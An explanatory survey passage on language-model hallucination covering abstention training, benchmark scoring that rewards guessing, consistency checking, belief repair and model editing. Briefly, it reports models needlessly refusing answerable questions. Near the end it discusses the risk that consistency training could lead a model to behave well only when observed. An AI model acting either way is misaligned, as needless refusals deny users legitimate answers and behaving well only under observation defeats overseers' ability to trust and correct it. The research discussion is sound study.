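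The bound is informative only if δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is small. Pre-training tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it accepts, scaling all those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training should already have made that change. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because most true text consists of other statements. The theorem therefore shows only that a model can't be both calibrated in this sense and free of errors if it often fails to tell true statements from false ones.

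### Facts that appear only once

Classification is hardest when facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues' second theorem assumes that each question's right answer is a random pick from a list, independent of every other answer, so that knowing a thousand birthdays is no help with the next. It also assumes that there is one way to state each answer, and that every training example gives either the right answer or "I don't know". Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

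err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the data. N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Singletons matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings were of species seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the training examples are singletons, about 20% of new text of the same kind will concern facts that are not in the training data. A calibrated model will produce statements about such facts at about that rate, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

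Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of all birthday facts wrong. The exact guarantee is weaker and depends on the amount of data. If δ, their measure of miscalibration, is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million training examples but only 8% with one million. They also show that an efficient training method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher. The bound matters little for facts such as Australia's capital, which appears many times in the training text.

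Some errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. The third theorem covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer and no option to abstain. If the best classifier that a type of model can provide misclassifies a share opt of the test items, the model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) × opt, where C is the smallest number of options on any question. This bound does not assume that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues apply it to an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. The model must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The two words before the blank are "out of" in both cases, so the model can't tell them apart and is wrong at least half the time.

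A better model can avoid this kind of error without abstaining. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A model with search can look up a birthday it doesn't know, but it must still decide what to say when the search finds nothing.

### Why tests reward guessing

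Fine-tuning could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate an abstention below a partly false answer.

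"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a model breaks even by answering when its confidence equals t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, it can expect 0.6 points and should guess. At 90% confidence, it can expect 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6 points, even with the penalty.

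Stating the target lets one model do well at every level of caution, because it can answer more questions when the penalty for errors is small and fewer when it is large. If a test does not state its penalty, developers have to choose a level of caution in advance, and a model that suits one test will do badly on another.

The rule treats all errors as equally serious, and its three categories leave out less specific answers. Someone who doesn't know the exact date of Kalai's birthday may know that it is in autumn, and saying so avoids falsehood without refusing to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They show that tests create an incentive to guess, but don't measure how much hallucination this incentive causes. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

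### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Xu and colleagues (2024) treated the truth as a function that gives one correct output for each input. As *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) explains, they proved that any language model makes infinitely many errors in some possible world. The proof constructs a world whose right answers differ from the model's outputs.

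This limit still allows errors to be rare. A program that was wrong only about powers of ten would make infinitely many errors, but only ten among the first billion numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that, with enough good training data and suitable algorithms, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* argues that this guarantee can fail because future questions may not resemble the training data.

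The proof by Xu and colleagues also allows only one right output for each input, whereas a real system may say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a database and a calculator, which answers "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8" and abstains on everything it can't look up or calculate. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had earlier proved that calibrated models must hallucinate, but their theorem doesn't rule out such a program either, because it isn't calibrated to any body of text. Sometimes a true answer is available even when neither "yes" nor "no" is right. For example, a system can correctly reply to a question about whether the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets, is true by saying that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it.

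However, a system that avoids all errors by abstaining must provably leave some answerable questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly if it may abstain on the rest. In a classical example, a system must either predict whether a computer program will print "yes" or "no", or abstain. Someone can write a program that runs the system to get its prediction about that same program, then prints "no" if the prediction is "yes", and "yes" if the system predicts "no" or abstains. The system can avoid an error only by abstaining, although anyone can find the answer by running the program. The objection that Turing answered in 1947 rested on a limit of the same kind, and Imamura's theorem extends that limit to harder classes of question. The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee,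 but doesn't imply that a system must abstain often in ordinary use.

A third group of results concerns breadth, meaning how much of the set of valid statements a system can produce. They build on a model of learning by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in which an algorithm sees examples from a hidden set and must generate new members of it. Suppose it has seen 4, 8 and 12, and knows that the set is either the even numbers or the multiples of 4. It makes no errors if it sticks to multiples of 4, but it may miss half the set. If it tries 6, it may gain breadth or make an error. Further examples would settle this case, but if there are infinitely many possible sets, the algorithm may never be sure which one is the hidden set.

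Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if a hidden set is on a known list, an algorithm can eventually generate only valid new examples from it. But *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) notes that their method covers less and less of the hidden set. That paper proves that, in general, an algorithm can't avoid all errors if it must also achieve breadth on time, though the errors can be rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of error rate and breadth, there is a collection of possible sets for which an algorithm can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. These papers use "consistency" to mean the avoidance of invalid output, not freedom from contradiction. Their results matter most for systems that must produce varied text, because a system that answers factual questions needs only one true answer to each.

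### Training a model to abstain

None of these proofs says how many right answers a real model must give up. Three experiments from 2026 provide estimates for small models.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount, r, for "I don't know". Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which is 65% when r is 0.3.

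In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The system showed an answer only if this estimate exceeded a target of 65% or 85%. Their scoring rule is a rescaled version of Kalai and colleagues' rule.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained models to say "I'm not sure" without using any correct answers in training. They measured the probability each model assigned to its own answers, and trained it to respond this way to the questions where that probability was lowest.

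The table compares each model's results per 100 questions before and after these changes. Some figures are calculated from the published rates, and those for Asaria and colleagues' two models (the last two rows) assume that the original model answered every question. For comparison, the final column shows how many errors a model would avoid for each right answer it lost if it abstained at random.

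| Model and test | Right answers | Wrong answers | Errors removed per right answer lost | With random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, medical exam (r = 0.3) | 65.4 → 48.0 | 27.3 → 10.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Granite 3.3 2B, medical exam (r = 0) | 44.8 → 15.0 | 48.6 → 6.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 45.3 → 26.4 | 34.1 → 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 14B, NQ-Open | 14.8 → 5.4 | 42.3 → 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
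| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 55.5 → 31.8 | 44.5 → 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions | 34.0 → 7.3 | 66.0 → 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Every system did better than random abstention, so each could partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Still, all lost more than a quarter of their right answers, and the last lost nearly four-fifths. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so their figures are rough.

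Too high a reward for abstaining can lead a model to abstain on every question. Granite did so with r at 0.3, while Qwen still answered 58% of the questions. Their difference in accuracy may explain this. When it had to answer every question, Granite got 46.8% right, which would earn an average of −0.06, far below the 0.3 for constant abstention. Qwen got 67.5% right, which would earn 0.35.

Training can also fail to produce any abstention. On mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so training had almost no abstentions to reward, and afterwards it never abstained. It still got better at mathematics, going from 46% right and 54% wrong to 66% right and 34% wrong. Another version, which Jha and colleagues first taught to abstain, got 35% right and 26% wrong. This more cautious version would score better only if the penalty for a wrong answer were almost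 four times the reward for a right one.

Terven and colleagues had similar difficulty when they trained the answering model itself. Their 12 runs didn't show that any change they tried reliably helped. They point out that if all of a model's sampled replies to a question are answers, raising the penalty for errors lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model gets no signal to abstain. The trained models also responded only weakly to the stated target. In the two versions compared, raising the target from 65% to 85% cut about two percentage points from the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered. This counts against relying on stated targets alone, at least for a model of this size.

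Their selector gave a clearer improvement. It answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. Of the selector's answers, 14.5% were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the filter's. But when they applied the selector to NQ-Open without retraining, it scored slightly worse than a system that always abstained, partly because automatic grading rejected some correct answers. A human check of a sample corrected some of those grades but didn't show that the selector beat constant abstention.

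Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between their method and one that used the right answers to decide which questions a model should decline. Both methods had to rely on some sign of doubt, and a model can be confidently wrong. In one of their analyses, 36% of all questions received a wrong answer that the confidence signal failed to flag. Wrong answers are much rarer in the table, so that analysis must involve less abstention.

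### How a model settles on answering

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why they answer questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the text provided. For each question, they compared the model's most probable first token for an ordinary answer with its most probable first token for a reply such as "I don't know". This comparison, made before the model wrote anything, correctly predicted whether it would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

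They then traced the preference to individual parts of each model. Typically, only about 5% of the parts they examined had a clear effect. The parts that made answering more likely mostly acted in earlier layers, while those that made abstaining more likely acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A model can therefore contain information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

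By default, the models wrongly abstained on 32% of answerable questions and answered about 30% of unanswerable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the parts that favoured abstention, the models answered about 20% of unanswerable questions but abstained on about 42% of answerable ones. The change made the models more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

A small program trained on the activity of these parts did better, reducing needless abstentions to 12.7% and raising the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, to 81.4%. Those figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only to about 25%, so most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital.

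Prompting a model to abstain can also cause needless refusals. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, told GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence, and the model stopped giving unsupported answers on a set of 50 questions. It also refused one of the ten answerable questions, which is weak evidence of how often needless refusals occur. A separate filter, based partly on whether the model's answers agreed with one another, caused no needless refusals. But when two sources conflicted, it let through seven answers out of ten, because the model picked one source and consistently repeated its claim.

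More reasoning doesn't reliably help a model recognise what it can't answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, which found that training models to reason worsened their abstention by an average of 24% across two pairs of models. The models sometimes used the extra reasoning to invent information missing from the question. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 challenged about 45% of them, while GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, challenged about 35%.

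### How the penalty for error changes a ranking

Three versions of Jha and colleagues' Qwen model show how much a ranking depends on the cost of an error. Each score below is the number of right answers per 100 questions, minus the penalty for the wrong ones:

| Version | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 67.5 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 35.0 | −30.0 |
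| May abstain | 65.4 | 27.3 | 65.4 | 38.1 | −16.5 |
| Trained to abstain (r = 0.3) | 48.0 | 10.3 | 48.0 | 37.7 | 17.1 |

The version that must answer ranks first without a penalty and last with a penalty of 1 or 3. At a penalty of 1, the gap between the other two versions is too small to be meaningful on a test of this size. At a penalty of 3, both versions without abstention training score worse than a model that never answers.

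The same problem affects leading models. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software. According to Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*, in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet measured on the test, 57%, but a "hallucination rate" of 86%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. Its score would be 57 with no penalty for wrong answers, 20 with a penalty of 1, and −54 with a penalty of 3.

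Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, so it abstained far more often than GPT-5.5 when it didn't know the answer. It would outscore GPT-5.5 at a penalty of 1 if it answered at least 42% of the questions correctly, and at a penalty of 3 if it answered just over 26% correctly. To outscore a model that answered nothing, it would need about 52% at the higher penalty. These calculations assume that the models would behave the same way if they were told the penalty.

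OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it had the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad index of ability. To apply its own penalty for errors, a hospital would also need to know how often each model is wrong and how often it abstains.

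## Whether consistency can be checked and enforced in a large model

A test for contradictions does not require knowing the correct answers, so a hospital could in principle apply one to every statement a model produces. But the work of testing rises steeply with the number of statements, and someone still has to decide what to do about each contradiction.

### The cost of checking

A set of statements built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not" is consistent if the simple statements can be labelled true or false in a way that makes the whole set true. Such a labelling is quick to check but can be very hard to find. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, but nobody has found such a method.

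Comparing statements two at a time takes less computation. Ten thousand statements form 49,995,000 pairs, and a program that judged a thousand pairs a second would finish in about 14 hours. It would miss any conflict that takes three statements to produce, such as "Canberra is Australia's capital", "Sydney is Australia's capital" and "Australia has only one capital". Checking every group of three at the same rate would take more than five years, and would still miss conflicts that take four or more statements to produce.

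Even checking pairs requires a very accurate program. If it wrongly reported a conflict in one of every thousand compatible pairs, it would raise about 50,000 false alarms. Programs that read ordinary language make mistakes far more often than that on difficult cases. In Semnani and colleagues' study of Wikipedia, human checkers rejected nearly half of the conflicts that their program flagged.

One way to avoid such judgements is to translate the statements into formal logic and give them to a solver, a program that searches for a labelling that works. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) tested the translation step in Logic-LM, a system that pairs a language model with a solver. Depending on the model and the test, the solver could run between 1% and 94% of Logic-LM's own translations. A method that builds each formula in pieces and checks each one as it goes raised this to 99%. A translation that runs can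 still be wrong. If it uses one symbol for "the shop is open" on Monday and on Tuesday, the solver will find a contradiction that isn't there. If it uses unrelated symbols for "capital" and "seat of government", the solver may miss a real one.

Consistency is even harder to check when statements involve "every" and "some". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) notes that no program can determine, for every set of axioms, whether it implies a contradiction. A program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there is none, it may search forever. This limit matters less in hospitals than in mathematics, because questions about doses and symptoms are seldom so abstract.

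A language model has no list of statements to check for consistency, so a tester has to choose questions, and the model may answer differently if the tester words them another way. Such tests can reveal contradictions but can't prove that there are none.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, made the problem manageable by keeping a list of a model's beliefs. Their system stores each of the model's yes-or-no answers as a belief, weighted by the model's confidence. It also has a set of rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. A solver then flips beliefs between true and false to minimize the total weight of the flipped beliefs plus the penalties for any rules still broken.

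Suppose a model accepts both "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "Sydney is Australia's capital", and breaking the rule that they can't both be true carries a penalty of 1. The table gives the penalty for each option for two versions of the model. The first is 90% confident about Canberra and 60% confident about Sydney, while the second is 60% confident about Canberra and 90% confident about Sydney.

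| Option | Cost if Canberra has 0.9 and Sydney 0.6 | Cost if Canberra has 0.6 and Sydney 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reject Canberra | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reject Sydney | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reject both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The solver makes both models consistent. In the first, it corrects an error by rejecting Sydney, but in the second, which has a confident misconception, it rejects Canberra, the true answer. If the rule's penalty were only 0.5, the solver would leave the contradiction in place in both models.

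Related beliefs can change the result. Suppose the second model also has a belief, with a weight of 0.8, that Australia's parliament is in Canberra, and there is a penalty of 1 for breaking the rule that the city with the parliament is the capital. Rejecting Canberra as the capital now adds a penalty of 0.6 plus 0.8 for giving up the belief about the parliament, or 1.4 in total. Rejecting Sydney still adds only 0.9, so the solver correctly keeps Canberra.

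Kassner and colleagues report a real case of this kind. Their model's beliefs included both "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a vertebrate". They also included "a pine is a tree", so changing "plant" to false would have broken other rules, and the solver changed "vertebrate" instead. But related beliefs can also lead the solver to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The model correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" false, but it labeled "a rat catches mice" and "a rat has a tail" true. Several weak rules linked these traits to cats, and together they led the solver to conclude that a rat was a cat.

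On balance, the repairs helped. Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules that came mostly from an existing database of common knowledge. Consistency, measured as the share of rules its answers satisfied among those whose condition it accepted, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts, rose from 69.3 to 85.8.

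The size of the accuracy gain depended partly on the kind of mistake the model made. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle was a bathroom. A model that answers "yes" too often will break many rules of the form "nothing is both a bird and a fish", and the usual repair is to withdraw a "yes". The same rules would help less with a model that wrongly rejected true statements.

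Kassner and colleagues also tried showing the model its earlier answers before each new question. Showing it well-chosen answers raised the F1 score to 79.5 without the solver and 86.6 with it. This method can also spread mistakes. After answering early on that a poodle was not a mammal, the model changed its answer about whether a poodle was a dog.

The main obstacle to using this system more widely is supplying the rules. People selected and checked them by hand for 121 general concepts, and a system that answers the public's questions would need rules for almost every subject. Kassner and colleagues suggest asking the model for the rules, which would save labour but add the model's mistakes to the rules as well as the beliefs. The repairs also don't change the model itself, so anyone who asks it directly will still get the old contradictions.

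### Training a model to follow rules

Developers can put the rules into training instead. One method is the semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give it as

loss = −log P(rule)

Here P(rule) is the probability that the rule holds, calculated from the model's probability for each statement as if the statements were independent. If the model gives 0.9 to Canberra and 0.6 to Sydney, the probability that both are true is 0.54. The rule that only one can be true then has a probability of 0.46, and the loss is about 0.78. Lowering Sydney to 0.1 would cut the loss to about 0.09.

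Calanzone, Teso and Vergari have trained language models with this loss, in work that began with *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). This training changes the model itself, so the model's answers no longer depend on a separate store, as they do with a solver. But like the solver, the loss favors the belief the model is more confident in, whether or not it is true. In the example, the model is more confident in Canberra, so a small reduction in the probability of Sydney lowers the loss more than an equal reduction for Canberra. If the model were more confident in Sydney, reducing the probability of Canberra would lower the loss more. The loss also falls to zero if the model rejects both cities, so the training needs another goal that rewards true answers.

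Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, dispense with hand-written rules. They rely on the fact that a model can often recognise what follows from a statement even when it is a poor judge of whether the statement is true. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes some claims, called seeds.
2. For each seed, it writes further statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
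3. It estimates the probability that each statement, including the seed, is true.
4. A program finds the most probable set of true and false labels that respects the implications and contradictions.
5. The model trains on the statements labelled true. For tests of fact-checking, it also trains on calling the rest false.

Suppose the seed is "Sydney is Australia's capital", and the model gives it a probability of 0.6. The model gives 0.2 to an implied statement, "Australia's parliament is in Sydney", and 0.7 to a contradicting one, "Canberra is Australia's capital". If the seed is true, the implied statement must be true and the contradicting one false, for a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.036. If the seed is false, the most probable labels for the other two are false and true respectively, which gives 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.224. The program therefore labels the seed false, although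 the model gave it a probability above 0.5.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, using true and false claims about people, places and things from the CREAK dataset. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without any labelled training data. Without the program's search for consistent labels, it reached 77.5%. But training on the seeds alone, with no implications or contradictions, gave 80.0%, and the results varied too much between runs to show that the full method was better.

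They also measured contradictions on 250 pairs of similar claims, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The model had not trained on these pairs, so they show whether the benefit extends beyond the training statements. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Both called true (%) | Both judged correctly (%) | Both called false (%) | Both judged wrongly (%) |
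|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 36.8 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| Trained on seeds only | 20.4 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 3.2 |
| Trained with contradictions | 12.0 | 47.6 | 36.8 | 3.6 |
| Trained with implications and contradictions | 19.2 | 49.6 | 27.6 | 3.6 |

All three kinds of training made the model contradict itself less and judge more pairs correctly. They also made it call both claims false more often, which is always a mistake in this test but not a contradiction, since Zendaya might have been raised in neither place. The version trained with contradictions contradicted itself least and called both claims false most often, but it judged no more pairs correctly than the version trained on seeds alone. Some of the improvement in consistency therefore came from rejecting more claims.

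Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method makes the right answer to a question more probable if two conditions hold. The seeds that lead to the question must each have a probability of at least p* of being correct, and seeing a correct related answer must multiply the chance of a right answer by at least 1/p* on average. If 80% of the seeds are correct, for example, seeing a correct related answer would have to raise a 40% chance of being right to at least 50%. The theorem therefore assumes that the model is already mostly right about related matters. They also warn that someone could use the method to train a model on a consistent set of falsehoods.

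### Matching a model's answers to its own judgements

A model can also contradict itself by giving an answer and then answering "no" when asked whether it is correct. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to avoid this in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. A correct answer can be improbable simply because people seldom give it, which is a problem for the obvious method of making an answer more probable whenever the model judges it correct. For example, a model asked for a noble gas will output "helium" far more often than "oganesson", though both are right.

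Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. The corrected score is

score = log p(answer, when asked for a right one) − log p(answer, when asked for a wrong one)

Suppose a model outputs "helium" with a probability of 0.3 when prompted for a noble gas, and 0.003 when prompted for something that isn't one. For "oganesson" the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.00003. The first probability in each pair is 100 times the second, so the two answers get the same score. For "hydrogen" the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1. The model is more likely to output "hydrogen" than "oganesson" when prompted for a noble gas, but "hydrogen" correctly gets a much lower score, since hydrogen isn't a noble gas.

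The correction comes from a theorem about an ideal speaker that gives only answers it believes correct, or only answers it believes incorrect when asked for those. For such a speaker, the score matches the log-odds of its judgement that the answer is right, apart from a term that Rodriguez and colleagues ignore because they can't observe it. The term disappears if the speaker chooses a phrase equally often whether it is looking for a right answer or a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models aren't ideal speakers and may be poor at giving wrong answers on request.

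The training compares two answers to the same question and raises the score of the one that the model judges more likely to be correct. It also uses some labelled answers to keep both the answers and the judgements accurate. Rodriguez and colleagues tested three models on following instructions, writing code and classification. Compared with the best earlier method, the training raised the correlation between scores and judgements by up to 0.27, and the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one by up to 7.3 percentage points. The models' judgements did not get worse. On these tasks, the models were better at judging answers than at producing them. If a model's judgements were worse than its answers, the same training could make it more consistent and less accurate.

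### Consistency as a relation between answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that methods like these are all versions of one procedure. Ordinary fine-tuning scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults such as sycophancy, which may appear only when someone compares answers given to different users. Pres and colleagues therefore define consistency as a relation. If questions are related, for example by having the same meaning, their answers must be related in a matching way, for example by being equivalent. A set of answers scores 0 if it satisfies the relation and −1 if it doesn't.

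They describe three ways to use this score in training:

- **Hard constraint:** training considers only versions of the model that satisfy the relation, and chooses the one that does best on the ordinary training goal.
- **Soft penalty:** training adds the consistency score, multiplied by a number λ, to the ordinary goal. A larger λ means giving up more of that goal for consistency.
- **Projection:** a program finds the closest set of answer probabilities that satisfies the relation, and training moves the model towards it.

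Projection shows most clearly that the relation requires matching answers but not correct ones. Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and gives the right answer, 7, with a probability of 0.9. When a user suggests 14, that probability falls to 0.3. Assume that the model answers 14 the rest of the time. If the two answers are drawn separately, both will be 7 in 27% of cases and both will be 14 in 7%. Projection uses the closest probabilities under which the answers always match, which keep these proportions and so give 7 a probability of 79%. If the probability of 7 on the plain question had been 0.6, both answers would be 7 in 18% of cases and 14 in 28%, and projection would give the wrong answer a probability of 61%.

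This is why Pres and colleagues would combine consistency with other training goals. One of the objections they answer is that the method only replaces one difficulty with another, since someone must now specify the relations. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than writing consistent answers, and that language models can do much of the judging.

Relations are easier to specify wrongly than that reply suggests, as one of their own formulas shows. It requires a model to give opposite verdicts on any two statements that contradict each other. But such statements can both be false, as "Sydney is Australia's capital" and "Melbourne is Australia's capital" are. A model that correctly rejected both would break the rule, which should only forbid accepting both.

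Pres and colleagues concede that a model trained for consistency can avoid contradiction by becoming too cautious to be useful. They propose also rewarding the model for being helpful and specific, or keeping it close to its earlier version. The double denials in Akyürek and colleagues' results seem to be a mild case of this problem, which suggests that developers should measure how much a model still asserts as well as how often it contradicts itself.

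They also accept that consistency may reduce a model's abilities, or make it rigid where its answers should depend on the context. A doctor and a child, for example, might need different explanations of the same illness. They leave open when consistency helps and when it does harm, but argue that a model whose behaviour people can predict and audit could be worth some loss of accuracy. Whether a hospital should accept that loss depends on its size, which the paper doesn't estimate.

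Another objection is that AI researchers have often built logical structure into their systems, and larger, more general models have later outperformed those systems. Pres and colleagues reply that they would leave the model's design alone and apply the structure only to its answers. This avoids one drawback of the older methods but doesn't show that the training will still be useful as models grow.

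Their paper also discusses the safety risk that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to see itself as a system that people train and test, which it could use to behave well only under observation. They answer that a model trained to describe its own behaviour faithfully should be easier to oversee, though they admit that consistent explanations don't guarantee honest ones. Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can strengthen an existing fault adds to this worry.

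Pres and colleagues want developers to find particular inconsistencies that cause trouble and train models against those. They say they are not aiming for perfect consistency. They hope that a model trained to respect some relations will also respect others, much as models trained to follow some instructions learn to follow new ones, but the paper reports no experiment to test this conjecture.

### Why changing one fact leaves others behind

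Updating a consistent model can make it inconsistent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish norms for beliefs held at the same time from norms for how beliefs should change. Both apply when an engineer edits a fact in a model, because the new belief must fit the ones that remain.

Suppose a model has learned that Boris Johnson is Britain's prime minister, and an engineer then trains it on a sentence that names Rishi Sunak instead. The model should then name Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty, as the prime minister's wife. But the training only makes that sentence more probable. It doesn't require the model to work out what else must change, so the model may go on naming Carrie Johnson.

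A model can fail almost completely to draw even very simple consequences from the statements it was trained on. Akyürek and colleagues trained a model on statements such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence". It then answered 95.3% of questions correctly when asked for the fact in the same direction, but only 2.2% when asked in reverse, as in "Who is the child of Karen Lawrence?" When the model first wrote out implications of each statement and was trained on those too, accuracy rose to 48.3% in the reverse direction but fell to 87.9% in the original direction. For descriptions such as "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", the method raised reverse accuracy only from about 3% to between 11% and 16%.

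They also tested questions that combine an edited fact with others, using invented changes such as moving the origin of country music to Britain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after different numbers of edits:

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the new facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT, which changes selected parameters directly | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
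| MeLLo, which stores the new facts and looks them up | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Deductive closure training | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

Deductive closure training did best in each column, but it was still wrong on most questions, and its advantage shrank as the number of edits grew. In this version, the model combined each new fact with related things it already knew and trained on the conclusions. MeLLo's score shows that storing the right fact is not enough if the model is poor at combining it with others. All these results come from Llama 2 7B, so a current model that can reason at length over a page of updates might do much better.

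More training may not solve the problem completely, because it is often unclear what an edit should change. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) sets out 12 open problems in three groups, which concern how to define the task, how to build tests for it, and whether language models have beliefs that anyone can edit. Engineers want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences. For example, if an engineer makes a model believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, it is unclear whether the model should also believe that the parliament moved there or that it never sat in Canberra. Theories of belief revision for symbolic programs use a ranking of beliefs to make this choice, but a language model doesn't come with one.

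Some facts used in earlier tests are also too vague to have definite consequences. Hase and colleagues give the example "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which can be true or false depending on what counts as living that way. A test that accepts only one answer may mark a reasonable interpretation wrong.

Hase and colleagues propose a partly artificial setting in which researchers can evaluate edits more formally. Because researchers decide in advance how the facts in this setting depend on one another, they can work out which answers an edit should change and which it should leave alone. But success there may not carry over to facts about the real world, whose connections nobody has listed.

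Before editing a model, an engineer should list the consequences that matter, then test each one after the edit. A hospital that changes a recommended dose in a model, for instance, should also check the model's answers on the dose for children, the maximum daily dose and the number of tablets in a prescription.

### Whether larger models are more consistent

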